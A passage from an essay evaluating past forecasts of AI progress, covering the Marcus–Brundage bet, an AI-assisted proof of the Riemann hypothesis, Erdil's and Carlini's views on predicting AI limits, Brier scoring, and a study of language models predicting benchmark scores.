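- writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize;
- writing screenplays that could win an Oscar;
- making Nobel-class scientific discoveries;
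- translating proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus stakes $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Forecasters on Metaculus put that chance at 14.5% in October 2025. Marcus had also predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025. Taylor judged that prediction correct, saying AI had solved perhaps one, the reading task.

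The events of 2026 improved Brundage's chances on several tasks. Models mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and Claude wrote a 17-million-line computer-checkable proof, though the task in the bet is to translate existing proofs into that form. The Riemann proof might also count as a discovery of the required class, but the task allows little or no human involvement, and Levent Alpöge guided the work. Brundage will lose the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, and the books and screenplays could easily account for two failures. In August, Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor.

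A survey of AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025 is even harder to score. Most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Their answer had no deadline, and what counts as a "current approach" has changed since, as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. A researcher could have given that answer and also expected everything that happened in 2026. The survey is good evidence that most researchers doubted pure scaling, but it did not forecast what the following year's models would do.

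### The Riemann hypothesis, weeks before its proof

Few predictions failed as badly as those about the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize such problems because they are "pretty sure" a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

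In October, the month before the proof came, Tao thought that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). The New Indian Express reports a more pessimistic version of the remark, in which a solution would not come before 2050 and would need a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.

Other forecasters were less pessimistic but also far off. One week before the proof, they still expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. They had already received a strong hint on October 6, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician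 at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026).

One early result does not prove that a forecast of 2035 was unreasonable. If 2035 was the median, the forecasters may still have given a proof in 2026 a chance of several per cent. But other forecasts about mathematics make the error look more systematic. An expert survey reproduced in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gave 2037 as the date when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top journals. Cotra, who expected much faster progress than most people, gave a paper of that standard only a 20% chance in 2026.

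Tao underestimated AI when he reasoned about what one particular problem would require, but his forecast for mathematics as a whole was much better. In December 2025, he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. By late November 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in under three months.

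The optimists got the date wrong too. One forecast in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No model did, but AI solved one the next year, so this forecast was much closer than the forecasts that gave 2035 or 2050.

### When a trend helps and when it doesn't

Ege Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often more reliable than reasoning from first principles for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters should reason from first principles about how hard the task is. The human brain is useful evidence because it proves that a task is possible with a certain amount of computation and experience.

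Erdil's main example of misplaced extrapolation is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that language models could affect (20%), the share of those worth automating (23%) and the cost savings on them (about 15%). Erdil accepts this estimate for slightly better versions of the models of the time. But the calculation keeps the list of tasks fixed, and new abilities have repeatedly made such lists obsolete. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

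The forecasting record largely supports Erdil's warning about extrapolation. In the 2025 survey, people predicted scores fairly well on tests where models already had some success. But extrapolating from earlier scores would have been little use for MATH in 2021, when the best score was 7%, or for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when it was 0.5%.

Erdil's alternative involves much more guesswork. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for GPT-4. But developers lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ so far. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers of ten between those figures, which gives a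 20% chance of success if the amount needed is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model.

The result depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly, and nobody knows whether that is right. But Erdil's reasoning has an advantage over arguments from architecture, which also start from first principles. He only needs to show that a task is possible with certain resources, so a new method that makes the task easier would let it be achieved sooner, but wouldn't refute him.

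Erdil also predicted that AI would reach human level soonest in abilities for which it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people especially efficient methods. Science fits that description better than seeing and moving do. A widely cited 2023 study had instead treated jobs that require scientific skills as harder for language models to automate. AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics than in household robotics, as Erdil's view implies. However, proofs are easy to check, which would also explain this pattern, so his successful prediction does not establish that he was right about the cause.

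### Naming a limit in advance

From about 2018 to 2021, Nicholas Carlini considered language models toys with no practical use. He was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next token would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs or form an internal model of the world. He now says he was wrong. He knows of no physical law that caps language models, and he asks sceptics to say in advance where they think the limit is.

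In March 2025, Carlini suggested that a sceptic might claim language models can never learn a board game from its rules, produce anything better than their training data, reason beyond a fixed number of steps, or create new knowledge. He thought models had already partly passed all of these limits except the last. A sceptic who chose new knowledge would have had to decide in November 2026 whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts. Carlini had foreseen this difficulty, which arises because most new work applies old ideas to different problems. A limit is therefore useful only if it comes with a test, as in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

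Carlini also offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could supply tasks that people find trivial but no model would soon solve. He gave the models a 70% chance of winning within a year or two. ARC-AGI-3 was not designed for this challenge but comes close to what he described, and a model achieved a full score in the adapted setup eight months after the benchmark's release.

His own forecast was deliberately wide. He considered a plateau possible, but he also would not have been surprised if models outperformed experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. The forecast's weakness is that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

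The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how this caution affects accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who is always 90% confident scores 0.17 if right 80% of the time but 0.33 if right only 60% of the time, and has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat the person who always answers 50%. Few people who confidently said what language models would never do have been right that often, and neither have the people who repeatedly predicted that AGI would arrive the following year.

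### Asking a language model for the forecast

Language models can also predict how well a model will do on a test from a description of the test alone. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers, in a dataset they first called PRECOG and later EvalCast. For each result, they described the task and how the researchers had run it, leaving out the test's name and any scores, and asked other models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

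GPT-5's forecasts were off by about 15 points on average. Always guessing the overall average would have been off by 21 to 23 points, so the descriptions helped, but not enough for precise forecasts. GPT-5 was better at comparing two versions of a test under otherwise identical conditions. It usually predicted which one would produce the higher score, especially when the gap was large.

Memory of published results does not seem to explain GPT-5's performance, since the model did about as well on 79 results that had only just appeared online. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average, a larger error than GPT-5's on the same questions.

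For comparison, the median forecasts in the 2025 survey were off by about ten points on the four tests scored in percentages, although they looked a year ahead. Those forecasters knew the current scores, which probably helped more than any description of the tests. Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In about a third of them, the predicting model had underestimated how mistakes compound over several steps. In another third, its prediction was too close to the score that random guessing would produce.
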